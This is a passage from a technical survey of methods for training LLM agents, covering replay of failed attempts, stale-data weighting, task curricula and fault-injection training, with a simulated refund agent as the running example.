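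The trained agent recovered from 16.2% of its failures when tested immediately after the error, 14.3% after 5 steps, 9.7% after 10 and 5.0% after 15. It recovered from none of the 95 failures tested at 20 and 25 steps. The recipe for the training data included takeovers at both delays, so asking for later takeovers may not solve the problem. Once the original screenshot is gone, the agent has to suspect an error and go back to look for it.

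A text-based refund agent can keep a much longer history than an agent that stores screenshots. But it could lose the evidence in the same way if its harness replaces old steps with a summary. Hu and colleagues suggest adding a separate memory and a way to roll the system back.

### FailForge: another attempt with advice

In *FAILFORGE*, Lv, E and colleagues (2026) had the teacher model, Kimi-K2.6, attempt 2,401 repository tasks five times each in OpenHands. It failed all five attempts on 832 of them. Developers normally discard such tasks because there is no successful trajectory to train on.

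The researchers gave the teacher five more attempts at each of the 832 tasks under three conditions: without help, with a short hint about the particular bug, or with a "procedural skill". A skill is a page of general advice covering when it applies, what constraints a correct fix must meet, common mistakes and how to investigate. For example, it might include advice to check every place that uses a changed name, without identifying the name or file.

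The model that writes the skill sees the failed attempts and the correct fix. A second model, GPT-5.4, rejects skills that would let a reader reconstruct the fix. This filter missed about 22% of the skills that humans judged to give too much away.

If the teacher now succeeds, the software removes the skill from the trajectory and adds the trajectory to the training data. The table gives the percentage of tasks that two Qwen3.5 students then solved on the first attempt.

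| Added to the ordinary data | Tasks recovered | 4B, Verified | 4B, Multilingual | 9B, Verified | 9B, Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 59.6 | 52.3 | 63.6 | 59.7 |
| More unaided attempts | 119 | 63.0 | 55.7 | 66.4 | 61.3 |
| Attempts with hints | 352 | 63.8 | 51.7 | 65.2 | 60.7 |
| Attempts with skills | 218 | 66.2 | 55.7 | 67.2 | 61.3 |

Hints helped the teacher solve the most previously failed tasks, but students trained on those trajectories did worse than students trained on the smaller set produced with skills. A hint may let the teacher skip the search for the bug, which leaves the student without an example of how to find it. Another test supports this explanation. When the teacher received advice written for a different task in the same repository, skills kept 59.3% of their effect and hints kept only 20.8%.

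The evidence that skills work better than additional unaided attempts is weaker. On SWE-bench Verified, skills led by 3.2 points for the 4B student but only 0.8 for the 9B student. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the two methods tied for both students. Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated runs of one agent can differ by 2 or 3 points on Verified. Much of the benefit may come from adding solutions to hard tasks, however the teacher finds them.

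To check that the gain didn't come from having more data, Lv and colleagues replaced part of the ordinary data with the same number of recovered trajectories. The 4B student's score still rose from 59.6% to 63.8%, so the recovered trajectories were more useful for training than the ones they replaced. This test doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the skills and how much from harder tasks. Separating the two would require the same swap with trajectories from unaided attempts.

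None of the training repositories appear in either benchmark, so the students had not seen the test projects during fine-tuning. The harness test was less strict, because every student's training data included 100 Claude Code trajectories. The researchers added them because students trained only in OpenHands made up OpenHands-style calls when they ran in Claude Code. With them, the 4B student trained with skills solved 62.6% of Verified, compared with 59.4% for the one trained on additional unaided attempts. Its repair methods may have carried over, but it needed examples of the new call format.

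All the students learned from the same teacher, so the differences between them can't be due to the teacher. The teacher can account for much of their shared improvement over the original model, whose 4B version solved 54.0%. The students never trained on the failed attempts themselves, so training didn't directly encourage them to copy those errors, but it also gave them no practice in continuing from them.

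### Hints without a teacher's solution

A related method removes the teacher's actions from the data. In *Hindsight Hint Distillation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an expert model compares a failed attempt with the correct fix and writes a hint, usually one sentence long. The student retries the task with the hint, then trains on its successful attempt with the hint removed.

A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model initially solved 43.0% of SWE-bench Verified. It reached 51.2% with this method and 44.0% when it trained only on its unaided successes. A version with longer, more explicit plans reached 45.6%. The student wrote every action in the new trajectories rather than copying another model's solutions, but the expert and the correct fix supplied information it lacked.

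These results seem to conflict with FailForge, where hints were often no better than extra attempts. But in FailForge the hints went to a strong teacher, and a much smaller student then copied the teacher's solutions. Here the student learned from solutions it could produce itself with a little help. Nobody has compared skills with hints when the student makes the attempts in both cases.

An agent may also fail a task every time because the task is impossible. Some coding tests require details that the issue leaves out, and a hint based on the correct fix can supply those details. The student then learns to produce an answer it had no way to work out. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) avoids this problem by using benchmarks with human-checked tasks, including ALFWorld and a verified version of τ²-Bench. The finding in its title is a reason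 to test any replay method on tasks other than the repaired ones.

### Socratic-SWE: new tasks from old attempts

A failed attempt can also indicate what the agent should practise next. *Socratic-SWE* (Xiao, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same Qwen3.5-9B model to write repair tasks and to solve them. A larger model reads the Qwen model's past attempts and summarises recurring mistakes and useful methods as skills. Guided by those skills, the Qwen model then writes new bugs and tests in real repositories.

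Software accepts a task only if it passes four checks. The task and tests must have a valid format, refer to code that exists, run reliably, and distinguish broken code from repaired code, with at least one valid repair available. The researchers also compare the update that a new task would cause with the update from a trusted set of held-out tasks. If g is the first update's direction and G the second's, the task-writer's reward is

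$$R=V\cos(g,G)$$

where V is 1 for a valid task and 0 otherwise. A valid but irrelevant task therefore earns little. The trusted tasks influence what the agent trains on, so a developer can't also use them as the final test.

After three rounds of 12,000 tasks each, the model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 42.6% to 50.4%. It reached 46.2% without the skills and 48.0% with skills written by people. The 2.4-point gain over human-written skills suggests that the agent's own attempts contain useful information about what it needs to practise.

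A stronger teacher explains little of this gain, since the final score was 49.8% when the 9B model summarised its own attempts. The model learned to solve the new tasks through RL, not by imitating its old failures, although a badly written task could still have rewarded the wrong behaviour.

On Terminal-Bench, which involves other kinds of work, the score rose from 10.1% to 14.6%. This suggests some transfer beyond repairing repositories, but the gain is only four tasks. Progress also slowed, with scores of 51.6% after four rounds of training and 52.0% after five. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the fixed set of repositories, which revealed fewer and fewer new weaknesses to work on. Agents trained on tasks made from their failures therefore still need new repositories.

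### When stored attempts go stale

RL normally discards each attempt after one update, which is wasteful when an attempt takes many slow tool calls. But an old attempt reflects the choices of an older policy. To correct for this, a developer can weight it by the importance ratio

$$\rho=\frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(a\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid h)}$$

where a is the recorded action and h the history before it. For a whole attempt, the ratios multiply. If the current agent is 10% less likely to take each of 20 recorded actions, the attempt's weight falls to about 0.12 (0.9²⁰). A few other attempts may get very large weights and dominate the update.

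Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, express the loss as an effective sample size. For n stored attempts,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+\operatorname{Var}(\rho)}\le n\,e^{-D}$$

where D measures the difference between the current and old policies (their KL divergence). If D is 2, then 100 stored attempts are worth at most 14 fresh ones.

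The researchers therefore reduce an attempt's priority as it ages:

$$p=(|r|+\epsilon)\,e^{-\Delta/\tau}$$

r is the reward, ε is a small constant, Δ is the number of training steps since the attempt, and τ sets the rate of forgetting. When τ is 500, priority halves about every 350 steps.

On a question-answering task with a search engine, a 7B model reached a success rate of 0.508 when trained only on fresh attempts. Adding ordinary prioritised replay lowered this to 0.336, while replay with the age adjustment raised it to 0.742. The best rate of forgetting, set by τ, depended on the task. In the easier of two versions of Sokoban, the best score was 2.30 with τ at 500, but with τ at 1,500 replay failed completely and the best score was −0.90. Replay did not help on tasks that were already easy.

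These are the best scores during training, and the agents with replay also received extra updates for each batch of new attempts. The comparison therefore measures how well a method uses experience, but it does not control for computing time. It also does not test transfer, because the agents were trained and tested on the same kind of task.

The experiment is better evidence about stale data than about learning from failures. If a wrong answer earns a reward of 0, the formula gives it almost no priority, so the agent mostly replays successes. Failures that earn negative rewards, as in Sokoban, can get high priority. There is no teacher, and an RL update makes actions with a negative advantage less likely, so replaying failures doesn't directly teach the agent to repeat them.

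ReTerm's queue avoids most of this problem. It reuses the old failed state but collects new attempts from it, and the update covers only the new actions. The failed states can still become outdated if the agent no longer makes those mistakes, so the queue puts the newest ones first.

### A replay procedure for the refund agent

None of the main experiments above trained an agent on a transaction API, where replaying a failure has the added danger of repeating real transactions. For example, if a failed attempt refunded $25 twice and the developer reruns the recorded calls on the shop's current records, the customer gets another $50. The following procedure combines the safest parts of these methods and is meant for a simulated shop.

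1. Save the complete starting state of every attempt, including the simulated date, because a request that was valid on Monday may fail on Friday if the return period has ended. Save the final state as well, before the grader runs.

2. Collect failures from the current agent and confirm that each task has a correct outcome, which may be a refusal. Repair or remove tasks with faulty graders. Set aside failures caused by the harness or a server.

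3. Find the first wrong action that the agent didn't undo. If the attempt contains unrelated earlier mistakes, correct them or choose another attempt, so that it is clear which error the agent has to repair.

4. Restore the starting state before replaying any calls. Run the recorded calls up to the chosen point, then compare the records with those from the original attempt. In this example, the order should show exactly $50 refunded. Discard the case if anything differs.

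5. Begin the repair at several delays, such as 0, 5, 10 and 20 steps after the error. Let the agent try first, then give it hints, and bring in a teacher only if it still fails. Restore the same failed state before each new try. If the money can't be recovered, the correct continuation is to stop and report the overpayment to a person.

6. Grade the whole final database, as in a recovery test. Also reject repairs that break a shop rule or succeed only after pointless repetition.

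7. Remove the hints and any message that announces the failure. Keep the failed calls and their replies in the history, but compute the SFT loss only on the repair. Mix these examples with ordinary successful attempts and with cases where nothing is wrong, so that the agent doesn't learn to look for an error in every order.

8. Train a second model on the same number of tokens of clean demonstrations, with the same teacher where one is involved. Test both models and the untrained one in a shop that supplied no training data. Count how often each model makes a first error as well as how often it recovers, because a higher recovery rate is little help if the agent also makes more mistakes.

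9. Collect new failures from the updated agent and retire the oldest ones. For RL, start fresh attempts from the saved failures. If stored attempts also enter the updates, reduce their weight with age and check the held-out shop regularly for a decline.

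## Ordering tasks and environments during training

A curriculum is a rule for choosing which tasks or environments to train on, and in what order. It is usually meant to keep the agent from practising tasks that are too easy or too hard to learn from. A curriculum may speed up learning in the training environments without helping the agent in unfamiliar ones, so its effect on transfer needs to be tested separately.

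### Why GRPO needs groups with mixed results

The rewards in a GRPO group provide no learning signal when every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. If a group has n independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, the chance that it contains both successes and failures is 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table shows how this chance varies with p.

| Success rate per attempt | Mixed group, 4 attempts | Mixed group, 8 attempts |
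|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 8% |
| 5% | 19% | 34% |
| 20% | 59% | 83% |
| 50% | 88% | 99% |
| 80% | 59% | 83% |
| 99% | 4% | 8% |

Tasks that the agent solves half the time produce mixed groups most often, because the slope of this curve, n[(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ − pⁿ⁻¹], is positive below p = 0.5 and negative above it. The curve is fairly flat in the middle. With eight attempts, any success rate between 20% and 80% gives at least an 83% chance of a mixed group, so a developer only needs to avoid the extremes. At a success rate of 1%, the agent needs about 100 attempts on average to produce one mixed group.

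Once a group contains both successes and failures, their balance matters less. If a share q of the attempts succeed, the average size of the advantages is 2√(q(1 − q)). This is 1 when four of eight attempts succeed and 0.66 when one of eight does.

Groups that mix successes and failures can be scarce in practice. In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent attempt each artificially created bug four times. Of the 63 groups of attempts, 47 contained only failures, 3 only successes and 13 a mixture, so GRPO could not compare successes with failures in about four fifths of them.

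Developers can keep only the tasks that an agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails, but the right set depends on the agent. *TreeFlex* (2026) describes a filter that kept 217 of 500 coding tasks for one training method and 191 for another, with only 158 in both sets. Small samples can also make a learnable task look impossible. An agent with a 5% success rate fails all eight attempts about two thirds of the time, so a developer who permanently drops every task after eight failures will lose many that the agent could learn. Results can also be mixed for reasons unrelated to skill. If a refund call times out at random in half of the attempts, an agent that behaves identically each time will still get mixed results.

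Developers were choosing tasks by what an agent could learn from them before language-model agents existed. Prioritised level replay, a method from about 2020, trains agents on computer-generated game levels. It favours levels where the agent's recent predictions of its future reward were far off. It also revisits levels the agent hasn't played for a long time, because the errors measured on them may be out of date. GRPO has no second model to predict rewards, so developers who use it usually choose tasks by success rate instead.

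### Easy tasks first, within one environment

Xi and colleagues, who found uneven transfer from single-environment training, also tested task order. They split each of their five environments into easy and hard tasks by how often the untrained 7B model succeeded. They trained on one half, on both halves shuffled together, or on one half after the other. The table gives scores on all of each environment's test tasks, with the best in bold.

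| Model and environment | One half only (better of the two) | Shuffled | Easy, then hard | Hard, then easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, WebShop | 85.2 (hard) | 87.9 | **88.7** | 85.7 |
| 3B, SearchQA | 36.6 (easy) | **41.8** | 38.5 | 37.7 |
| 3B, TextCraft | **76.9** (easy) | 73.9 | 76.3 | 73.0 |
| 3B, ALFWorld | 93.8 (hard) | 91.8 | **94.4** | 93.6 |
| 3B, BabyAI | 87.3 (easy) | 86.6 | **89.3** | 88.6 |
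| 7B, WebShop | 84.2 (hard) | **86.5** | 83.0 | 83.3 |
| 7B, SearchQA | **46.9** (hard) | 46.1 | 44.8 | 42.3 |
| 7B, TextCraft | 81.3 (hard) | 80.9 | **83.8** | 81.4 |
| 7B, ALFWorld | **95.4** (hard) | 92.0 | 93.6 | 91.1 |
| 7B, BabyAI | 87.2 (easy) | 88.8 | **90.2** | 86.5 |

The paper concludes that easy-to-hard training achieves the best results "in most cases", but it has the best overall score in only five of the ten. It does beat the reverse order in nine, by an average of 1.9 points across all ten. Its average lead over shuffled training is only 0.6 points, which is too small to count as a benefit when the test sets have 90 to 400 tasks. (The shuffled score for the 7B model in ALFWorld may be wrong, because the paper's separate scores for easy and hard tasks imply about 97. Easy-to-hard training doesn't come first there with either figure.)

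The share of mixed groups may explain some of the exceptions. The untrained 3B model solved only 2.3% of TextCraft's hard tasks, so 17% of groups would be mixed. Its score on those tasks rose to 42.2% after training on the hard half alone, 49.4% after training on the easy half alone, and 52.9% after training on easy tasks followed by hard ones. The 7B model already solved 10.4% of SearchQA's hard questions, so more than half of its groups would be mixed, and it did best when trained on those questions alone. An easy first stage probably helps most when the agent would otherwise almost never succeed, though the researchers didn't test this.

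### One environment after another

An agent trained in one environment after another may forget what it learned earlier. Xi and colleagues trained the 7B model in one environment and then in another, for all 20 ordered pairs. The second stage lowered the score in the first environment by an average of 2.0 points. The largest loss was in TextCraft, where the score fell from 80.9 to 71.6 after training in SearchQA.

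Training first in another environment didn't usually help. In 5 of the 20 runs, the model scored higher in the second environment after the second stage than a model trained only there. On average, it scored 2.3 points lower. The researchers describe sequential training as matching or exceeding single-environment training, which is a generous reading of these figures.

Order had larger effects on the three environments that each model never trained in. Reversing a pair changed the score in an unseen environment by 7 points on average. The model trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA beat the one trained in the reverse order by 15.63 points in TextCraft and 10.00 in ALFWorld. But it scored 33.7 in WebShop, compared with 44.4 for the reverse order. The paper omits the WebShop result when it discusses this pair.

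The researchers attribute the gains in TextCraft and ALFWorld to an accidental easy-to-hard curriculum, from BabyAI, which gives detailed feedback, to SearchQA, which is strict and gives little. Their other results offer some support. BabyAI and WebShop both give partial credit and check actions leniently, while the other three environments give all-or-nothing rewards and check strictly. In five of the six pairs that combine a lenient environment with a strict one, starting with the lenient one gave a higher average over the three unseen environments, although in one of the five the lead was only half a point. These are single training runs, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

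Changing the order also couldn't make up for an unsuitable environment. Adding BabyAI after TextCraft cut the WebShop score from 38.3 to 23.0, and putting BabyAI first cut it to 18.0. When BabyAI was paired with ALFWorld instead, WebShop scores were 25.7 with BabyAI last and 13.6 with BabyAI first. All four sequences scored below the untrained model's 28.6. A developer with these results would do better to leave BabyAI out, or add an environment closer to WebShop, than to keep rearranging the stages.

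The researchers trained the model in all five environments, one after another. The final scores depended little on the order and were close to those from training on all five together, though the model was more prone to forgetting SearchQA and ALFWorld. The researchers tried only a few of the 120 possible orders.

This result is compatible with the large effects in the two-stage runs because the tests measured different things. After five stages, the model had trained on every test environment, and RL mostly preserved what it had learned. In the two-stage runs, order mattered most in environments the model had not trained on. The five-stage result is therefore reassuring for a developer who trains on every shop the agent will serve. It doesn't show that order is unimportant for a sixth environment, because the study had none left to test.

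### Bench2Robust's five phases of tool failure

A curriculum can also make the tools gradually less reliable while the tasks stay the same. In *BENCH2ROBUST*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B this way on 937 retail customer-service tasks and kept 402 for testing. Each tool call had a 40% chance of a fault, up to a limit per attempt. Six types of fault were explicit, such as a timeout or an authorisation error, and three were silent, such as an outdated order status.

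Random faults alone make it hard to judge the agent's decisions, since a pointless retry may succeed by luck. The researchers therefore assigned each attempt one of three scenarios:

- Retry: the original route still works despite occasional faults.
- Switch: one tool stays blocked for the whole attempt, but another can do the same job. For example, the agent can list all of a customer's orders when it can't look up one order directly.
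- Stop: every useful route stays blocked, so the agent should hand the customer over to a person.

Training moves through five phases, and the agent has to meet a condition before each of the first four ends.

| Phase | Most random faults per attempt | Retry / switch / stop | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100 / 0 / 0% | Average reward above 0.25 for three iterations |
| 2 | 2 | 80 / 20 / 0% | Switching and success rates both above 25% |
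| 3 | 5 | 60 / 40 / 0% | Same as phase 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 40 / 50 / 10% | Hands over more than 50% of impossible tasks, averages under 15 turns and does no worse on the others |
| 5 | 5 | 30 / 45 / 25% | Training ends, early if the agent hands over too often |

To get more mixed groups, the researchers gave failed attempts partial credit for correct actions and added notes to the model's prompt during training. Without partial credit, every attempt would have received the same reward on 38% of the tasks. The untrained model also rarely recovered from faults, so the notes listed alternative tools, rules for retrying, and how often earlier attempts had recovered from each kind of error with each tool.

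When the test included faults and the models had no notes, the untrained model solved 20.1% of the held-out retail tasks and the trained model solved 26.4%. Success without faults stayed at about 64%. The notes improved success with faults more than training did, raising it to 36.9% for the untrained model and 40.8% for the trained model.

The researchers then tested the trained model on three unseen domains, again without notes. Its score rose from 30.7% to 33.4% on airline tasks and from 13.5% to 15.0% on BFCL, the test of tool calls, where the gain amounts to three tasks out of 200. On telecom support, it rose from 19.3% to 20.2%, which is within the noise. Some of the recovery skill may have carried over, but even the largest gain was less than half the gain on retail tasks. The researchers trained each model only once and didn't train one on the same faults in random order for comparison,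 so the phases themselves may have contributed nothing.

Two features of the design would worry the owner of a refund agent. First, the agent gets no reward for a correct hand-over, because the researchers thought that such a reward could encourage it to give up too early. They don't claim that the agent learned when to stop. Second, the simulator never carries out a call that returns an explicit error, so retrying a timed-out refund is always safe in training. The first phase also consists entirely of attempts where retrying can work. At a real shop, an agent that habitually retries could issue the double refund described earlier, so a developer who copies this curriculum should include timeouts in which the refund went through.

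### Collapse without the KL penalty

The Bench2Robust training depended on a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the distance between the current policy π and a reference copy π_ref. For a given history h, it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_a \pi(a\mid h)\,\log\frac{\pi(a\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid h)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree. If the reference policy chooses equally between retrying and switching tools, and the trained agent retries 90% of the time, the divergence is about 0.37. Training adds this quantity, multiplied here by 0.02, to the loss, so a change in behaviour lowers the loss only if it raises the reward by more than it raises the penalty.

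Without the KL penalty, training collapsed within 25 to 30 iterations, and the agent's repetition rate passed 80%, even though any attempt with four identical calls received zero reward. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of attempts, so the rewards provide no training signal when every attempt repeats itself and scores zero. This may be why the agent kept repeating itself. The KL penalty still works in such a group because it doesn't depend on differences in reward.

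Not every curriculum needs a KL penalty. In *BuggyMLE*, Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) used none in most training stages and only a very small one in the last. Their agents didn't collapse early, though long training eventually lowered their scores on held-out tasks.

### Curricula that follow the agent's progress

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, raise the difficulty when faults stop making much difference. Their method, NoisyAgent, runs some attempts at each task under normal conditions and others with unclear customers or faulty tools. It measures the gap

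$$\Delta=\text{success rate without noise}-\text{success rate with noise}$$

and when the gap falls below 0.05, it makes that kind of noise more severe and more common, up to half of all attempts. It also compares noisy attempts only with other noisy attempts. Bench2Robust puts both kinds in one group, so an agent that recovers sensibly but still fails can be penalised for having had a harder attempt.

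The researchers trained Qwen3-8B in generated environments and tested it on τ²-Bench's retail, airline and telecom tasks, with and without added noise. Their training beat ordinary RL in all three domains, by 4 to 5.5 points with noise and by 1 to 2.5 points without it. The agent had not seen these services in training, but it had seen broadly similar kinds of noise.

This study also measured how much the schedule helped. On food-delivery tasks with noise, the full method, which increased noise gradually, scored 21.5%, and a version with a constant level of noise scored 20.0%, a difference of about six attempts in 400. Putting noise in every attempt lowered the score to 13.3%, below the 16.0% from training with no noise. Keeping some attempts without noise therefore mattered much more than increasing the noise gradually.

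SWE-growth adapts both the tasks and the training method. One copy of the model inserts bugs into real repositories, starting from 101 issues, and another copy, the student, tries to repair them. A stronger teacher model attempts the tasks that the student doesn't always solve. If the student fails all four attempts and the teacher succeeds at least twice, the student trains on the teacher's solution by SFT. The student then tries again, and trains with GRPO on tasks with mixed results if the teacher still does better. The bug-writing copy earns a reward when its task is useful for either kind of training. In a small trial, 12 steps of SFT turned three of five previously unsolved tasks into tasks with mixed results.

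The table compares this method with simpler ones that use the same student, Qwen3-Coder-30B. None of the training used TerminalBench's command-line tasks.

| Training | SWE-bench Pro | TerminalBench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 11.0% |
| SFT on the teacher's solutions | 30.8% | 9.8% |
| Self-made bugs, no teacher | 29.1% | 13.1% |
| Self-made bugs, with teacher | 29.9% | 14.7% |
| SWE-growth | 31.7% | 17.2% |

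Plain SFT does almost as well as SWE-growth on SWE-bench Pro but declines slightly on the more distant test, which a developer who looked only at SWE-bench Pro would miss. SWE-growth leads the version with a teacher by 2.5 points on TerminalBench, a difference that Liang and colleagues report is statistically significant over three evaluation runs. Those runs don't capture the variation between training runs. The two methods also reward the bug-writing copy differently, so the lead isn't due to task selection alone.

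BuggyMLE, which uses fixed stages, provides the clearest evidence against training at one level of difficulty. Wu and colleagues inserted bugs into machine-learning repositories and trained Qwen3.5-9B on repairs of increasing size, using the same 40 repositories at every stage of RL. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 issues from general Python projects, the untrained model solved 24.3%. Training only on easy repairs lowered this to 17.0%, and training only on hard repairs lowered it to 22.0%, while the full sequence raised it to 33.0%.

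The full sequence also began with a larger and more varied set of SFT data, and the researchers didn't train a model on the same repairs in shuffled order. Their result is good evidence for covering a range of difficulty, but it doesn't show whether the order mattered.

### Choosing an order for the refund agent

Shuffling tasks from all the available shops together is a sensible default. It did about as well as sequential training in Xi and colleagues' five environments, and the developer doesn't have to guess which order will help at an unseen shop. The main exception is tasks the agent almost never solves. For these, the developer can start with easier versions, give partial credit, or use a teacher's solutions until some attempts succeed. Sequential training may also be unavoidable when a new shop signs up after the first training run. The developer should then mix some old tasks into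 the new training and retest the old shops afterwards.

If the curriculum has stages, the developer should use the agent's results to decide when to move on, because a fixed number of steps may be too many for one model and too few for another. An increase in groups where every attempt succeeds is a useful sign that the agent is ready. If most groups contain only failures, the tasks are too hard and the developer should go back a stage. Too few attempts make these measurements unreliable. With 100 normal and 100 faulty attempts, the gap between two success rates near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, so NoisyAgent's 5-point rule would often trigger by chance. With 1,000 of each, the standard error is about 2 points. Every stage should include some easy and fault-free tasks to preserve old skills and to keep the agent from expecting a fault in every reply.

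Training reward is a poor guide to when to stop training, because it can keep rising while transfer gets worse and isn't comparable between stages whose tasks differ in difficulty. Wu and colleagues chose each saved version by its score on held-out tasks at that stage's target difficulty, which guards against overtraining but not against poor transfer. The refund agent's developer should choose by the score in a held-out shop and save the less similar clinic for the final test. The developer should also break down the shop score by type of request and type of fault, because, as *One to More, More to One* (2026) points out for coding agents, a steady average can hide gains in some categories and losses in others. One category should be duplicate refunds after a timeout, and an increase in these is enough reason to reject a version even if its average is better.
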